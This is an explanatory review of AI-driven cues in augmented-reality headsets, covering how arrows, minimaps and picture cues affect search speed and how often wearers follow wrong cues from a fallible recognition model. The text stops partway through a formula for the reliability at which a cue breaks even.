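# AI decision aids in augmented-reality headsets: attention, search performance and safety at work

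## What does a headset decision aid show, and how does it steer attention?

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images or text to a person's view of their real surroundings. People at work usually see it through a headset, which here means any head-worn device that shows images in the wearer's view, from bulky visors to display glasses that look like ordinary spectacles. A headset becomes a decision aid when its software also offers a judgement on the task. That judgement often comes from an AI model, which can make mistakes. The headset may show an arrow pointing to a part, a box around a suspected fault, or a line of text with the next step of a repair.

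A mechanic might need one valve from a bench that holds about fifty similar ones. The mechanic speaks the part number, a camera on the headset films the bench, and a recognition model picks the valve that best matches a stored picture. A green arrow then appears in view, and the mechanic turns until it changes into a circle around the chosen valve. The mechanic may or may not look again before reaching for it.

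### From camera to decision

Five steps come before the mechanic's choice, and the mechanic sees only the result of the last one. If an arrow points at the wrong valve, the mechanic can't tell from the arrow which step went wrong.

A headset decision aid relies first on its sensors. In *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared 14 hardware platforms and found that almost all have a camera, microphones and an inertial measurement unit, which measures how the head turns and accelerates. Some research and professional headsets, such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2, also have depth cameras, which measure the distance to surfaces, and eye trackers, which follow the wearer's gaze.

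In the next step, recognition, the model compares the objects in the camera image with a template of the target. Recognition can fail in poor lighting or a visually complex scene, as Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. The model may miss a target or mark the wrong object. The cue's reliability is the share of cases in which it is correct. Where the model runs affects how soon the arrow appears. The processors in current glasses can run compact image models, while larger assistants built on general-purpose models rely on a paired phone or a remote server. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, list added delay and dependence on a connection among the drawbacks of remote computing.

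The software must then work out where the valve is. A single camera image gives the valve's direction but not its distance, so the software combines the image with depth measurements to find the valve's position relative to the headset, *p*. Because that position goes out of date as soon as the mechanic moves, the software converts it into a fixed position in the room, *w* = *Rp* + *t*, where *R* is the headset's orientation and *t* is its location.

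Head tracking supplies *R* and *t*. The usual method, visual-inertial odometry, combines camera images with inertial sensor readings to track the head's movement. HoloLens headsets have a separate processor for this kind of work, which leaves the main one free for applications.

To draw the cue, the software reverses the conversion. With the head in a new orientation *R′* and location *t′*, the valve lies at *p′* = *R′*⁻¹(*w* − *t′*) relative to the headset, and the arrow has to point there. The software repeats this many times a second. Registration is how accurately an overlay lines up with the real object it belongs to. An error in any of these quantities worsens it, as does a delay while the head is moving.

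Finally, the wearer accepts the cue or checks it. The experiment by Warden and colleagues shows what checking can involve. Fifty-six psychology students at Colorado State University wore a HoloLens 2 and sat before 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks, spread over a half-circle on the floor, a table and a shelf. In each trial they studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for it. When they looked straight at an object, a box appeared around it, and they pressed a button to choose it. To check an object, they compared it with the picture before pressing. They could also choose a plain blue block to report that the target was absent.

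For half of these students, every cue was correct. The researchers told them so but still asked them to check. For the other half, the cue was wrong in two of the twelve trials with each kind of cue. In those trials, the real object that matched the cue was a look-alike that differed from the studied target in two features, such as colour and shape. The researchers had planned these errors in advance. A study with a scripted system like this is called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment when participants believe the system is automatic. The method lets researchers control reliability exactly, but it tests only the errors they thought to include. A recognition model could plausibly confuse a look-alike with the target, but a real model may also make stranger mistakes.

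### Two kinds of headset and a small window

Google's *Manage Android XR devices in your organization* divides headsets by how the wearer sees the real world. (Android XR is Google's operating system for headsets and glasses.) An optical see-through headset has clear lenses and overlays digital images on a direct view of the surroundings. It can only add light, so it cannot cover a bright object with a dark patch, and its images fade in strong sunlight. If the display fails, the wearer can still see the room. A video pass-through headset has outside cameras that stream the scene to screens in front of the eyes. Its software can cover or alter any part of the scene, so overlays can look solid and vivid, and they can also hide a real object completely. The wearer relies on the cameras to see everything around them, including hazards such as a step at the edge of a platform.

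Most optical headsets can draw on only part of what the wearer sees. The HoloLens 2, used in many studies of AR cues, covers 43 degrees from side to side and 29 degrees from top to bottom. If the valve is straight ahead and the mechanic turns 30 degrees to the left, the valve is 30 degrees to the right of centre, beyond the edge of the display at 21.5 degrees. The mechanic may still see the valve from the corner of an eye, but the software cannot draw a box around it, only an arrow inside the display pointing towards it. In the Colorado experiment the objects spanned 180 degrees, so the display covered less than a quarter of that span at a time.

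### Location or appearance, world or screen

A cue is a visual mark that shows the wearer where to look or which object matters. Location cues show where the target is, and appearance cues show what it looks like. When the head turns, a world-referenced cue stays on its target or keeps pointing at it, while a screen-referenced cue, such as a minimap, stays in a fixed place on the display. Warden and colleagues compared three cues that combine these properties differently, and the wearer had to use each one differently.

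Their arrow was a world-referenced location cue, and it became a circle once the wearer's gaze reached the target. The wearer then had only one object to inspect, but the picture of the target was gone, so they had to compare the object with their memory of the picture.

The minimap also gave the target's location, but in screen coordinates. It showed all the objects from above, with a yellow box around the target. The wearer had to mentally rotate this view to match the forward view, which takes time, and then confirm the object from memory, as with the arrow.

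The icon was a screen-referenced appearance cue, a picture of the target that stayed in the display throughout. It did not show where the target was, so the wearer still had to look through the objects. The wearer could then compare an object with the picture feature by feature, which Warden and colleagues expected to make the final check longer and more accurate.

The position of a cue in the display involves a separate trade-off between information access effort and clutter. Information access effort is the time and effort of moving the eyes, head and attention from one source of information to another, and reducing it is the basic reason for putting a cue in a headset. Looking from a valve to a tablet and back takes more time and effort than glancing at an arrow beside the valve. But material in the middle of the view creates clutter by hiding or competing with what the wearer needs to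 see, and a minimap with 48 objects creates more clutter than a single arrow. Warden and colleagues tested the trade-off by placing cues either at the centre of the display or 12.6 degrees lower, and found no overall difference in speed or accuracy. A shift of that size within such a small window is a weak test of either effect, and we can infer little from it about the much larger distance between a headset and a separate screen.

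### What a cue does to attention

Selective attention means processing some of what is in view at the expense of the rest. A mechanic reading a serial number may not register the colour of the label next to it. People cannot examine a whole bench closely at once, so without help they often search serially. Faced with fifty valves of the same size and colour, they inspect one after another until one seems right, and the time this takes grows with the number of valves. Guided search is quicker because a conspicuous feature rules out many candidates before any close inspection. If the wanted valve has a red handle, the mechanic looks only at red handles. In the guided search model, which Warden and colleagues take from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, a cue works the same way. A reliable arrow guides attention to a single candidate, while an icon helps only to the extent that the target has a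 feature that stands out.

A mark that appears or flashes suddenly can also capture attention involuntarily, as when a blinking box at the side of the display draws a mechanic's eyes away from a live wire. Making an alert harder to miss also makes a false alert harder to ignore. Warden and colleagues note that sudden cues work only when the target is already in the forward view, and that they may capture attention when the wearer is not looking for that target.

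Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking the evidence for it. A mechanic who fits the circled valve without reading its label shows this bias even if the valve is correct. The habit does no harm while the cue is right, so a highly reliable aid gives the wearer little practice in catching its errors. Warden and colleagues predicted that the bias would be strongest with the arrow, because it takes so little effort to use that it is the easiest cue to depend on.

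Attentional tunnelling means keeping attention on displayed information, or on what it points to, at the expense of other things that matter. For example, a mechanic might follow the arrow along the bench and not look at a pressure gauge rising into the red. Perfect recognition would remove the automation bias errors that come from following a wrong cue, but a mechanic following a correct arrow could still miss the gauge.

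Inattentional blindness is the narrower failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. The mechanic, concentrating on the circled valve, may not notice a colleague's hand resting on the bench a few centimetres away. This can happen without a headset, and people can miss an object even when their eyes pass over it. Keeping a worker's head up therefore does not ensure that they notice what is in front of them. An overlay can direct their eyes to the right part of the scene and still take up the attention needed to notice something there.

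### Devices in use in late 2026

Several headsets used in the research and early workplace projects have left the market. Google stopped selling Glass Enterprise Edition, a light monocular display for hands-free work, on 15 March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). Microsoft stopped making HoloLens in December 2024 and promises security updates until December 2027, according to its *HoloLens 2 release notes*. Magic Leap no longer sells its Magic Leap 2 and will support existing units until 31 December 2027. In August 2026, UC Today's *Magic Leap to Cut 193 Jobs as It Shifts From AR Headsets* (2026) reported that the company was moving from making its own headsets to supplying optical parts to other firms.

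Professionals still use these devices even though they have been withdrawn from sale. Williams (2026), in *HoloLens 2's Exit Exposes a Hardware Problem for Medical AR*, found several medical products that their makers still tie to the HoloLens 2, including a hip surgery system and a planning application that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Rick Beberman, a co-founder of Sira Medical, which makes the planning application, told Williams that health systems "don't want to invest in a sunsetting product". Moving software to a new headset requires new validation and regulatory work, so it can stay on old hardware for years.

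Newer devices are taking over part of the market. Samsung launched the Galaxy XR, a video pass-through headset, in October 2025 at $1,800, and Bayton's *Android Enterprise lands on Android XR* (2026) listed it in April as the only Android XR headset then shipping. In November 2026 the Chinese company XREAL launched Aura, optical see-through glasses for workplaces. *XREAL launches AURA Android XR glasses for workplaces* (Mitchell, 2026) gives their field of view as 70 degrees and their weight as under 95 grams. A single figure for field of view is usually the diagonal, which is about 52 degrees on the HoloLens 2. A wider field of view lets the software mark more targets directly and point at fewer of them with arrows, so results from the HoloLens 2 may not carry over unchanged.

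Aura keeps its weight down by moving some of the computing into a separate wired unit. Battery life is also a constraint. Gao and colleagues report 45 minutes for Snap's Spectacles, which display see-through AR, and about nine hours for the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have no display. Neither pair could show overlays continuously for a full working day on one charge.

The largest recent deployment shows wearers navigation and drop-off instructions, which are simpler than a box around an object. In November 2026 Amazon was giving thousands of display glasses to delivery drivers (Garland, 2026, *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers*). Amazon says that drivers can scan packages and follow walking directions without a phone, and that computer vision detects hazards such as pets or uneven walkways. It describes the design as a way to keep drivers' eyes forward, but a claim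 about where drivers look leaves open what they notice.

Many products sold as smart glasses, including six of the twelve that Yuan and colleagues list, have no display and so cannot show a visual cue. One of the six is Helix, a pair of safety glasses for workers that Viture announced with the chipmaker Nvidia in June 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *Viture, Nvidia XR AI partner for safety glasses that bring true smarts*). Camera or audio glasses like these can describe the correct valve aloud, but they cannot put an arrow on it.

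## How much do correct cues speed up a search?

In laboratory searches among about 20 to 30 objects, a correct cue that marked the target or pointed at it saved the wearer roughly three to six seconds, while a picture of the target saved about a second or no time at all. A simple model of search accounts for most of the difference.

### The serial search model

When someone searches serially, the average search time, ST, is

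ST = *a* + *nT*/2

where *n* is the number of objects other than the target, *T* is the time needed to inspect one of them and reject it, and *a* is a fixed cost, the time needed to confirm the target and press the button. The sum *nT* is divided by two because the searcher stops on finding the target, which happens on average halfway through the set. If the target is missing, the searcher has to inspect everything and the time rises to *a* + *nT*. According to Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a doctoral dissertation, measured search times do generally rise in a straight line as objects are added, and twice as steeply when the target is absent.

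A perfect location cue leaves one object to inspect, so the search time falls to *a* + *T* regardless of the number of objects, *n*. Compared with searching without a cue, this saves (*n*/2 − 1)*T*, which grows with *n*.

Warden and colleagues estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds from an experiment in which an arrow cut the search for a toy-block object from about 10 seconds to about 5. With the arrow, the model gives 4.6 + 0.33 = 4.93 seconds. Without it, 4.6 + 0.33*n*/2 must equal 10, so *n* = 2 × 5.4/0.33, or about 33, close to the 32 objects in the room. This agreement doesn't test the model, because two measured times are just enough to fix two unknowns, and a different pair of times would have produced a different *a* and *T* that fitted equally well. The journal version of the paper gives *T* as 0.29 seconds, which implies an *n* of about 37, a worse match to the number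 of objects in the room.

For the mechanic's bench of fifty valves, the same estimates predict a search time of 12.7 seconds without a cue and 4.9 seconds with one. These numbers are only a rough guide because the estimates come from toy blocks. But almost all of the cued time is *a*, which a better arrow can't shorten, so the mechanic can go faster only by confirming the valve more quickly or less carefully.

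The model does not apply to a target that stands out, such as a single red handle among blue ones, which people find at once however many blue ones there are. It has no term for turning the head, so in a room-sized search the time this takes has to be counted in *a* or *T*. It also predicts that the number of objects does not matter once there is a cue. But in an experiment on a wide desktop display, Warden found that cued searches still slowed down as objects were added. People may have checked some of the other objects, or they may have been looking for a second, uncued target that sometimes appeared.

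### Why a map costs extra and a picture saves little

With a minimap, the user also has to inspect only one object, but the search takes *a* + *T* plus the time needed to mentally rotate the view from above into the forward view.

A picture of the target doesn't show where it is, so the wearer still has to do most of the search. The search takes *a*′ + (*n* − *x*)*T*/2, where *x* is the number of objects the wearer can use the picture to rule out at a glance, for example because they are the wrong colour. The confirmation time *a*′ may be longer than *a*, because the picture stays in view for comparison.

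These estimates come from an experiment in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), which measured all three cues. The 25 volunteers were students and staff at Colorado State University and people from outside it. Each sat in the middle of a room wearing a HoloLens 2 and searched for block objects spread over a half-circle, eight times with each cue and eight times with none. Every cue was correct. The researchers excluded one person who had performed at chance.

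The remaining 24 took 10.2 seconds on average without a cue, 9.21 with the picture, 6.67 with the minimap and 4.87 with the arrow. The cues therefore saved about 1, 3.5 and 5.3 seconds (rounded to 1, 4 and 5 in the later paper). If the minimap and arrow differed only in the mental rotation required, that rotation took about 1.8 seconds. The error rate fell from 18.8% without a cue to 7.3% with the arrow. It was 10.9% with the picture, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.08), and the minimap made no reliable difference to accuracy.

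We can also put the picture's time into the equation. If confirmation took 4.6 seconds, as it did with the arrow, people still had about 28 objects to search, so the picture had helped them rule out only four or five. If confirmation took a second longer, the picture had helped them rule out about ten. We can't tell from the experiment which is right. In the 2023 experiment with 48 objects, part of which used unreliable cues, people were slower with the picture than with no cue.

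The cue's position mattered more in the 2022 experiment than in the later one. People were 0.8 seconds faster with the cue in the centre of the display than with it about 15 degrees lower. Warden and colleagues conclude that the central position helped with the arrow, but the gain was statistically significant only for the picture, at 2.2 seconds. With the minimap, the most cluttered of the three cues, people were if anything slightly slower when it was in the centre.

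The weakness of the picture cue matters for cheaper glasses. The HoloLens 2 and similar headsets have the sensors needed to point an arrow at an object. According to *Exploring the Role of Video Playback Visual Cues in Object Retrieval Tasks*, lighter models such as the Xreal Air and Vuzix Blade do not, and they commonly show an image of the object as it last appeared instead. Such an image could work better than the block pictures did if it also shows the shelf where the object stood.

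### Lines, wedges and arrows

An arrow at the centre of the display gives a direction, but the wearer has to judge how far to follow it. A gaze line runs from just in front of the wearer to the target, so the wearer only has to follow it to its end. A wedge is a long triangle whose tip lies on the target and whose size changes as the target approaches the centre of view.

Kelley's (2024) master's thesis, *Guiding Gaze, Evaluating Visual Cue Designs for Augmented Reality*, compared a wedge, a line and a three-dimensional arrow. Fourteen people wearing a Magic Leap 2 stood 2.5 metres from a wall on which the headset drew a grid of windows. One window held the target, a figure in a military helmet and vest, and 19 others held figures that resembled it to varying degrees. Each person searched 64 times with each cue and 64 times without. The average search took 6.16 seconds with no cue, 2.87 with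 the arrow, 1.88 with the wedge and 1.35 with the line. Accuracy rose from 87% without a cue to 99% with the line, and total head rotation fell by 73%.

Fitting the serial model to the line and no-cue times gives an *a* of about 0.8 seconds, against 4.6 for the toy blocks, and a *T* of about 0.57. The low *a* makes sense because people looked for the same soldier every time and could recognise him at a glance, while each block object was new and they had to compare it with a fading memory. The line saved 4.8 seconds, or 78% of the search time, while the arrow in the block experiment saved 5.3 seconds, or 52%. A percentage saving from one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to a task in which confirmation takes more or less time.

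Searches at work often have more than one target. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, built a virtual group of buildings with 70 windows and doorways and hid ten targets and twenty look-alikes in them. Participants could walk around an area of 8 by 8 metres and were not told how many targets there were. The software cued one target at a time, giving priority to targets already in view, then those in front of the wearer, then those behind. When the wearer marked a target, the cue moved to the next.

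The researchers used a virtual-reality headset so that errors in sensing or recognition could not affect the cues. They analysed data from 19 people, with an average age of 23, who took 33.93 seconds per search with no cue. The gaze line cut this by 22%, to 26.46 seconds. Searches took 28.22 seconds with the wedge and 29.25 with the arrow, but neither time differed reliably from the time with no cue. All three cues improved accuracy, which was 95% with no cue and 99.45% with the line. People also moved their heads less, between 7 and 8 metres per search with a cue and nearly 12 without one, probably because they needed to duck and lean less to look behind things.

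With ten targets, the line saved 0.7 seconds per target, compared with 4.8 seconds in Kelley's single-target search. A third of the figures were targets, so an unaided person soon comes across the next one, and a cue does not speed up the marking. Kelley and colleagues suggest that the arrow did poorly because it gives no distance and because a solid arrow seen end-on looks much the same whether it points forwards or backwards, which matters when the target may be behind the wearer.

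### Two cues at once

A box can't mark a target outside the display, and an arrow in the centre gives only a rough direction. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, tested whether people do better with both. Thirty-five people from the University of Michigan's engineering college, wearing a HoloLens 2, searched virtual images of open terrain 157 degrees wide. Each scene contained 18 objects such as bottles, cans, rocks and logs. Some trials used a cue that gave a general direction, some used a cue that marked the exact spot, and some used one of each.

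Correct single cues cut search time by 4.12 seconds on average and errors by 18.67 percentage points. Correct pairs of cues saved a further 0.76 seconds, mainly for targets more than 25 degrees from the centre, outside the wearer's immediate view. Warden and colleagues suggest that the direction cue starts the head turning the right way and the exact cue takes over once the target comes into the display.

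Warden's dissertation reports a very similar experiment with 33 psychology students in Colorado, including the time for each combination of cues. They took 9.11 seconds without a cue, 7.37 with only a minimap and 4.44 with only a central arrow. The table gives the mean time in seconds for the three cues that mark the exact spot, alone and in pairs, when every cue was correct.

| Exact cue | Alone | With minimap | With central arrow |
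|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow at the target | 5.68 | 4.34 | 3.05 |
| Highlighted outline | 4.98 | 4.68 | 3.04 |
| Gaze line | 2.88 | 3.27 | 2.75 |

Adding a central arrow to an outline or a local arrow shortened searches by about two seconds or more. Adding one to a gaze line, which already leads the eye from the display to the target, saved only 0.13 seconds, and adding a minimap to the gaze line made searches slower. Much of the average benefit of using two cues therefore comes from compensating for single cues that the wearer can't see at the start. The desktop experiment supports this interpretation, since people there could see the whole scene and adding a direction cue to an exact one brought no gain. However, the Colorado headset data do not confirm that pairs help more for targets outside the view, because pairs sped up searches by about the same amount for targets inside and outside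 it.

Both experiments also included a block of trials in which one cue in six was wrong. In Michigan, the wrong cue marked an empty spot while the real target was elsewhere. People made more errors when this happened, and the increase was similar with one cue or two. The paired cues were always wrong in the same way, as they would be in a real system that bases both on one recognition result, so their agreement gave the wearer no extra evidence. In Colorado, the wrong cue marked a different object, and people made errors 51% of the time, compared with 3% when the cue was right and 25% when they had no cue.

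### Adding sound

Sound cues can come from any direction without blocking the wearer's view. In an experiment in *Aurally Aided Visual Search in Three-Dimensional Space*, people searched a full sphere around them for a target among 1 to 50 distractors. A sound from the target's location shortened the search, whether it came from real loudspeakers or from a simulation of them. *Enhancing performance with multisensory cues in a realistic target discrimination task* reviews work by Begault in which airline crews searched better when a warning sound came from the target's position than when a voice called out "traffic, traffic!"

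The benefit of adding sound to a visual cue that already works is less clear. In *Using Visual and Auditory Cues to Locate Out-of-View Objects*, Binetti, Wu and colleagues (2021) surrounded each of 32 people with 16 virtual boxes, two metres away. One box turned pale yellow, and an arrow in the headset pointed to it. In some blocks of trials, a ringing alarm clock also seemed to sound from the box. The researchers drew the arrow either at the same depth as the boxes or only 40 centimetres from the face. The eyes turn inwards by different amounts for near and far objects, so nobody can see a near arrow and a far box clearly at the same time.

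When the arrow was at the right depth, adding sound did not make people faster, although they rated the task as less demanding. People were slower and less accurate with the near arrow, and adding sound recovered most of the lost time but not the lost accuracy. Binetti and colleagues suggest that sound helps people turn the right way but not pick out the target once they get there. They had no condition with sound alone, so they could not tell whether people combined the two cues or ignored the arrow. They also could not measure the time saved over an unaided search, because most people failed the task without a cue.

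Whether sound or visual cues speed up a search more also depends on how well the wearer can see. *Cross-Modal Guidance for Out-of-View Object Search in Simulated Prosthetic Vision* (2026) tested people who saw only a very coarse image, like that from a visual implant. Sound or touch made their searches about 25% faster than visual guidance did. The paper cites Marquardt and colleagues, who found the opposite in AR with a narrow field of view. In that study, people searched faster with a visual display of target positions than with sound and touch combined, though sound and touch left them more aware of their surroundings.

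### Students, short sessions and artificial targets

Kelley and colleagues reviewed about 30 earlier studies of search cues in AR and virtual reality. Except in studies where the software showed cues only at certain moments, they found no case in which people did worse with cues than with the baseline. The laboratory evidence that correct cues help is about as secure as it can be in this field, but how many seconds they would save at work is less certain.

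Most participants were students or young adults at universities, and they wore the headset for about half an hour to an hour. None of the experiments followed anyone for weeks, so they can't show whether the saving shrinks as workers learn a site or grows as they get used to the cue. Knowledge of a site probably matters a great deal. As Kelley notes, people look for a cup on a table and not on a sofa. A mechanic who knows that the fuel valves are on the left has a much smaller *n* than a student searching 32 block objects in no meaningful order, so the model predicts a smaller saving for the mechanic.

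The targets were also artificial in all but the block experiments, which used physical objects. In the others, the software drew both the target and the cue, so it already had the target's exact position and did not need to interpret a camera image. A working system needs time to recognise the object, so it saves the wearer time only if recognition is faster than the search it replaces. At 0.33 seconds per object, a system that took five seconds to find one of 32 objects would save almost nothing. Searches over a larger area, like the outdoor ones in *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall* (2025), also include time spent walking.

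In experiments with perfect cues, as Warden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022, people may have followed the arrow or the minimap without comparing the object with the one they had studied. When every cue is right, skipping that check causes no errors and shortens *a*. Some of the five seconds saved may therefore be time that a careful worker would still need for checking.

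## What happens when the cue is wrong?

People who see a wrong cue in a headset usually follow it. In the two experiments that measured this most directly, wearers answered correctly on only an eighth to a third of trials with a wrong arrow. Without a cue, they were right 65% of the time in one experiment and about 90% in the other. A fallible cue can still be worth having, depending mostly on how often it is wrong and how well the wearer would do alone.

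### Scripted errors

The fullest evidence comes from Warden and colleagues' toy-block experiment. Of their 56 students, 28 received cues that were 83% reliable, including two wrong cues of each kind. These students' instructions included a warning, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

On a wrong-cue trial, the object in the picture was not in the room, and the arrow or minimap marked its look-alike. The right response was to choose the blue block that stood for "not present".

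Students chose the right object 89% of the time when the arrow was correct. When it was wrong, they gave the right response 13% of the time, or on about seven of 56 trials. Results with the minimap were almost the same. With the icon, a picture of the target that stayed in view, accuracy fell from 80% when the cue was correct to 43% when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues had based their prediction about the arrow partly on an earlier study, in which a wrong arrow in a headset misled soldiers more than a wrong cue on a handheld display.

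The journal article also states that students with the icon correctly chose the blue block in 57% of the wrong-cue trials. This must be a slip, because the blue block was the only right answer on those trials and accuracy with the icon was 43%. The 57% is the share of wrong answers. The overall result supports this reading, since students overrode 23% of all wrong cues, which is the average of 13%, 13% and 43%. With 57% for the icon, the average would be about 28%.

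The icon's 43% is still hard to compare with the arrow's 13%, because on wrong-cue trials the arrow pointed at the look-alike, while the icon still showed the object the student had studied, which was missing from the room. Students with the icon could therefore compare the look-alike with an accurate picture, yet more than half of them got the answer wrong. Warden and colleagues plausibly attribute the icon's advantage to a more careful final comparison. But if a system misrecognized a spoken part number, it would show the mechanic a picture of the wrong valve, and a careful comparison would lead the mechanic to that valve. The experiment did not test an icon that was wrong in this way.

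Warden and colleagues also estimated how many of the errors came from automation bias. Unaided students made errors on roughly a third of trials, so the researchers attributed about half of the icon errors to ordinary misjudgement and the other half to the bias. They attributed nearly all the errors with the arrow and minimap to the bias. These estimates are rough because most unaided trials had a target and the wrong-cue trials had none.

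Students who caught a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while students who accepted it took 11. A student who doubted the arrow had to check the other 47 objects before reporting that the target was absent. At the estimated 0.4 seconds per object in this experiment, that check accounts for about 19 of the 30 extra seconds. Someone under time pressure has a strong reason to stop at the first plausible object.

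Even so, the unreliable arrow helped on average. Weighting students' accuracy with right and wrong arrows by how often each occurred gives about 76%, compared with 65% without a cue. But a student who always chose whatever the arrow marked would have scored 83%. Students missed 11% of the trials on which the arrow was right, which lowered their overall score by about nine percentage points. Catching a few wrong arrows raised it by only about two. Students whose cues were always right also did worse than the arrow alone would have, scoring 92% even though the instructions had told them that it was always correct.

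### A live recognition model

Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) replaced the script with a real recognition model in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*. The details are in Raikwar's doctoral dissertation, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024), which includes the study.

The model was a small version of YOLOv5, a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images. The researchers trained it on computer-generated images of the blocks, so it had never processed a photograph of a real one before the experiment. It processed images from a camera fixed to the front of a Varjo XR-3, a video pass-through headset, and a three-dimensional arrow pointed to whichever block the model labelled as the target. The model recognised blocks live, but the software already held the position of every block and matched each detection to the nearest one, which removed most of the errors a working system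 would make in locating an object.

Fifty-three people took part, most of them university students. Twenty-five used the live model, which was correct 88.9% of the time, and 28 used an arrow that was always correct. The researchers told both groups that the system might fail and that they should confirm its suggestions. Each person searched for the same 40 objects twice, once with the arrow and once without.

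The perfect arrow raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.8% and cut the average search from 9.16 seconds to 3.74. With the live model, accuracy was 89.6% without the arrow and 90.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, and the average search fell from 9.67 seconds to 8.31. The live model's 11% error rate thus removed the accuracy benefit and about three quarters of the time saving.

Wrong cues explain only part of the lost time. Even when the live arrow was right, searches took 7.3 seconds, about twice as long as with the perfect arrow. Raikwar attributes the general slowing to caution, since these participants had learned that the arrow could fail. The camera probably contributed too, because it covered only 69 degrees of a 180-degree array and the model could not detect a target until the wearer had turned roughly towards it. The perfect arrow could point to targets outside the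 view from the start. Any head-mounted camera has this limitation, however good the model, unless the system has already mapped the room.

Raikwar's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Raikwar reports 88.3% accuracy when the cue was right and 33.1% when it was wrong. Weighted by the model's reliability, these average 82.2%, but the reported overall accuracy is 90.7%. The 88.3% is probably a misprint for 98.3%, because accuracy with a correct cue would have to be about 98% to produce the overall figure, and the other group achieved 98.8% with a perfect arrow. The search times are consistent, because 7.3 seconds with a right cue and 16.32 seconds with a wrong one give a weighted average of 8.3 seconds, which matches the overall time.

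Raikwar also reports that participants followed 88 of the 112 wrong cues (79%). That leaves at most 24 correct answers (21%), which is below the 33.1% accuracy. Both figures could be right if 33.1% is the average of each person's own rate, because someone who met one wrong cue would then count as much as someone who met ten. Either way, people did far worse with a wrong arrow than the 90% they got right alone.

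### Did the real model mislead people more than the script?

Raikwar reports that people were right on 31% of wrong-cue trials with the live model, against 15% in the scripted experiment by Warden and colleagues (who themselves report 13% for the arrow). People with the live model also followed fewer of the wrong cues, 79% against as many as 87%. These figures indicate weaker automation bias with the live model, but Raikwar concludes that it was stronger and suggests that the live model's higher reliability was the reason.

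One measure does favour the claim. Compared with unaided search, a wrong cue lowered accuracy by about 56 percentage points with the live model and 52 with the scripted arrow. But this four-point difference is weak evidence, because the scripted figure rests on 56 trials and the two experiments differed in much more than the source of the errors. The live-model task was easier, since people found about 90% of the targets unaided, compared with 65% in the scripted-arrow task. The headsets, the instructions and the number of cue types also differed.

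The most important difference is probably whether the true target was in the room. In the scripted experiment it was missing, so a student who doubted the arrow could search everything and find nothing better than the look-alike. With the live model it was elsewhere in the array, so a second search could succeed, which may be why more people recovered. A mechanic could face either case. The model might circle the wrong valve while the right one sits two rows away, or circle a similar valve because the right one is out of stock.

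These two experiments can't show whether scripted errors understate or overstate the harm. A test would need the same room, targets and instructions for scripted and live errors, with the same error rate but wrong objects selected independently for the script. Raikwar writes elsewhere in the dissertation that the live results support the Wizard-of-Oz method of scripted errors. That is a better reading of the data, since most people followed a wrong arrow in both experiments.

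As new camera images arrive, a live model's best guess can move from one block to another during a single search, which scripts have left out. An arrow that jumps gives the wearer a hint that it is unreliable, while a scripted arrow points at the wrong object as steadily as at the right one. A real model's mistakes may also cluster, because they have causes such as poor lighting. A model that confuses two valves under one lamp will probably do so for every mechanic who works there.

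A wrong cue also misleads wearers less when they can easily see that it is wrong. That may be why the error rate with wrong cues was 51% in the outdoor scenes of Warden's dissertation, but 87% with the arrow and the look-alike blocks.

### Blind following and failed second searches

When a cue marks the wrong object, a person may choose that object without comparing it with the target. Or they may doubt the cue, search for a better match, find none, and return to the marked object. The second takes longer, so response times help to distinguish the two.

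Wrong-cue trials in the live-model experiment lasted 16.32 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for the others. If everyone had followed the cues blindly, the times would have been about the same. Raikwar takes the difference as a sign that people often noticed a problem and searched again, then gave up because by then they remembered the target poorly.

We can estimate how often people searched again after a wrong cue. Suppose they followed the cue blindly on some trials, taking 7.3 seconds, and spent extra time on a second search on the rest. The average time rose by 9 seconds, so the share of trials with a second search, multiplied by the length of that search, must equal 9 seconds. If a second search took about 10 seconds, like an unaided search in the same room, people searched again on about 90% of wrong-cue trials. If it took 20 seconds, they did so on 45%.

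People chose correctly on 21% to 33% of the trials. If they had doubted the arrow only on those trials, each second search would have had to last 27 to 42 seconds, about three to four times as long as a whole unaided search. It is much more likely that some people doubted the arrow and still chose wrongly. This estimate is rough, because a few very long trials can raise an average and some of the delay may come from the arrow changing its target. Raikwar does not estimate how often people used each strategy and notes that the study was not designed for it.

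In the scripted experiment, which reports times for right and wrong answers separately, students seem to have mostly followed the arrow blindly. Those who accepted a wrong arrow took 11.26 seconds, only a little longer than students usually took with an arrow. Students who gave a wrong answer with the icon took 37.55 seconds, compared with the usual 20 to 25 for an icon search, so many of them must have looked hard at the candidates and still made the wrong choice.

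How an employer can prevent these errors depends on their cause. Telling a mechanic to check the circled valve may help if the mechanic is not checking at all. It does little for someone who suspects the valve is the wrong one but has forgotten the part number. Both groups in these experiments had been warned, but they still did not challenge most of the wrong cues.

### When is an unreliable cue worth having?

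Let *r* be the cue's reliability, *c* the wearer's accuracy when the cue is correct and *w* the accuracy when it is wrong. The average accuracy with the cue is then

*A* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*

The cue is worth having, on accuracy alone, if *A* is higher than the wearer's unaided accuracy, *u*. Solving for *r* gives the break-even reliability:

*r* = (*u* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

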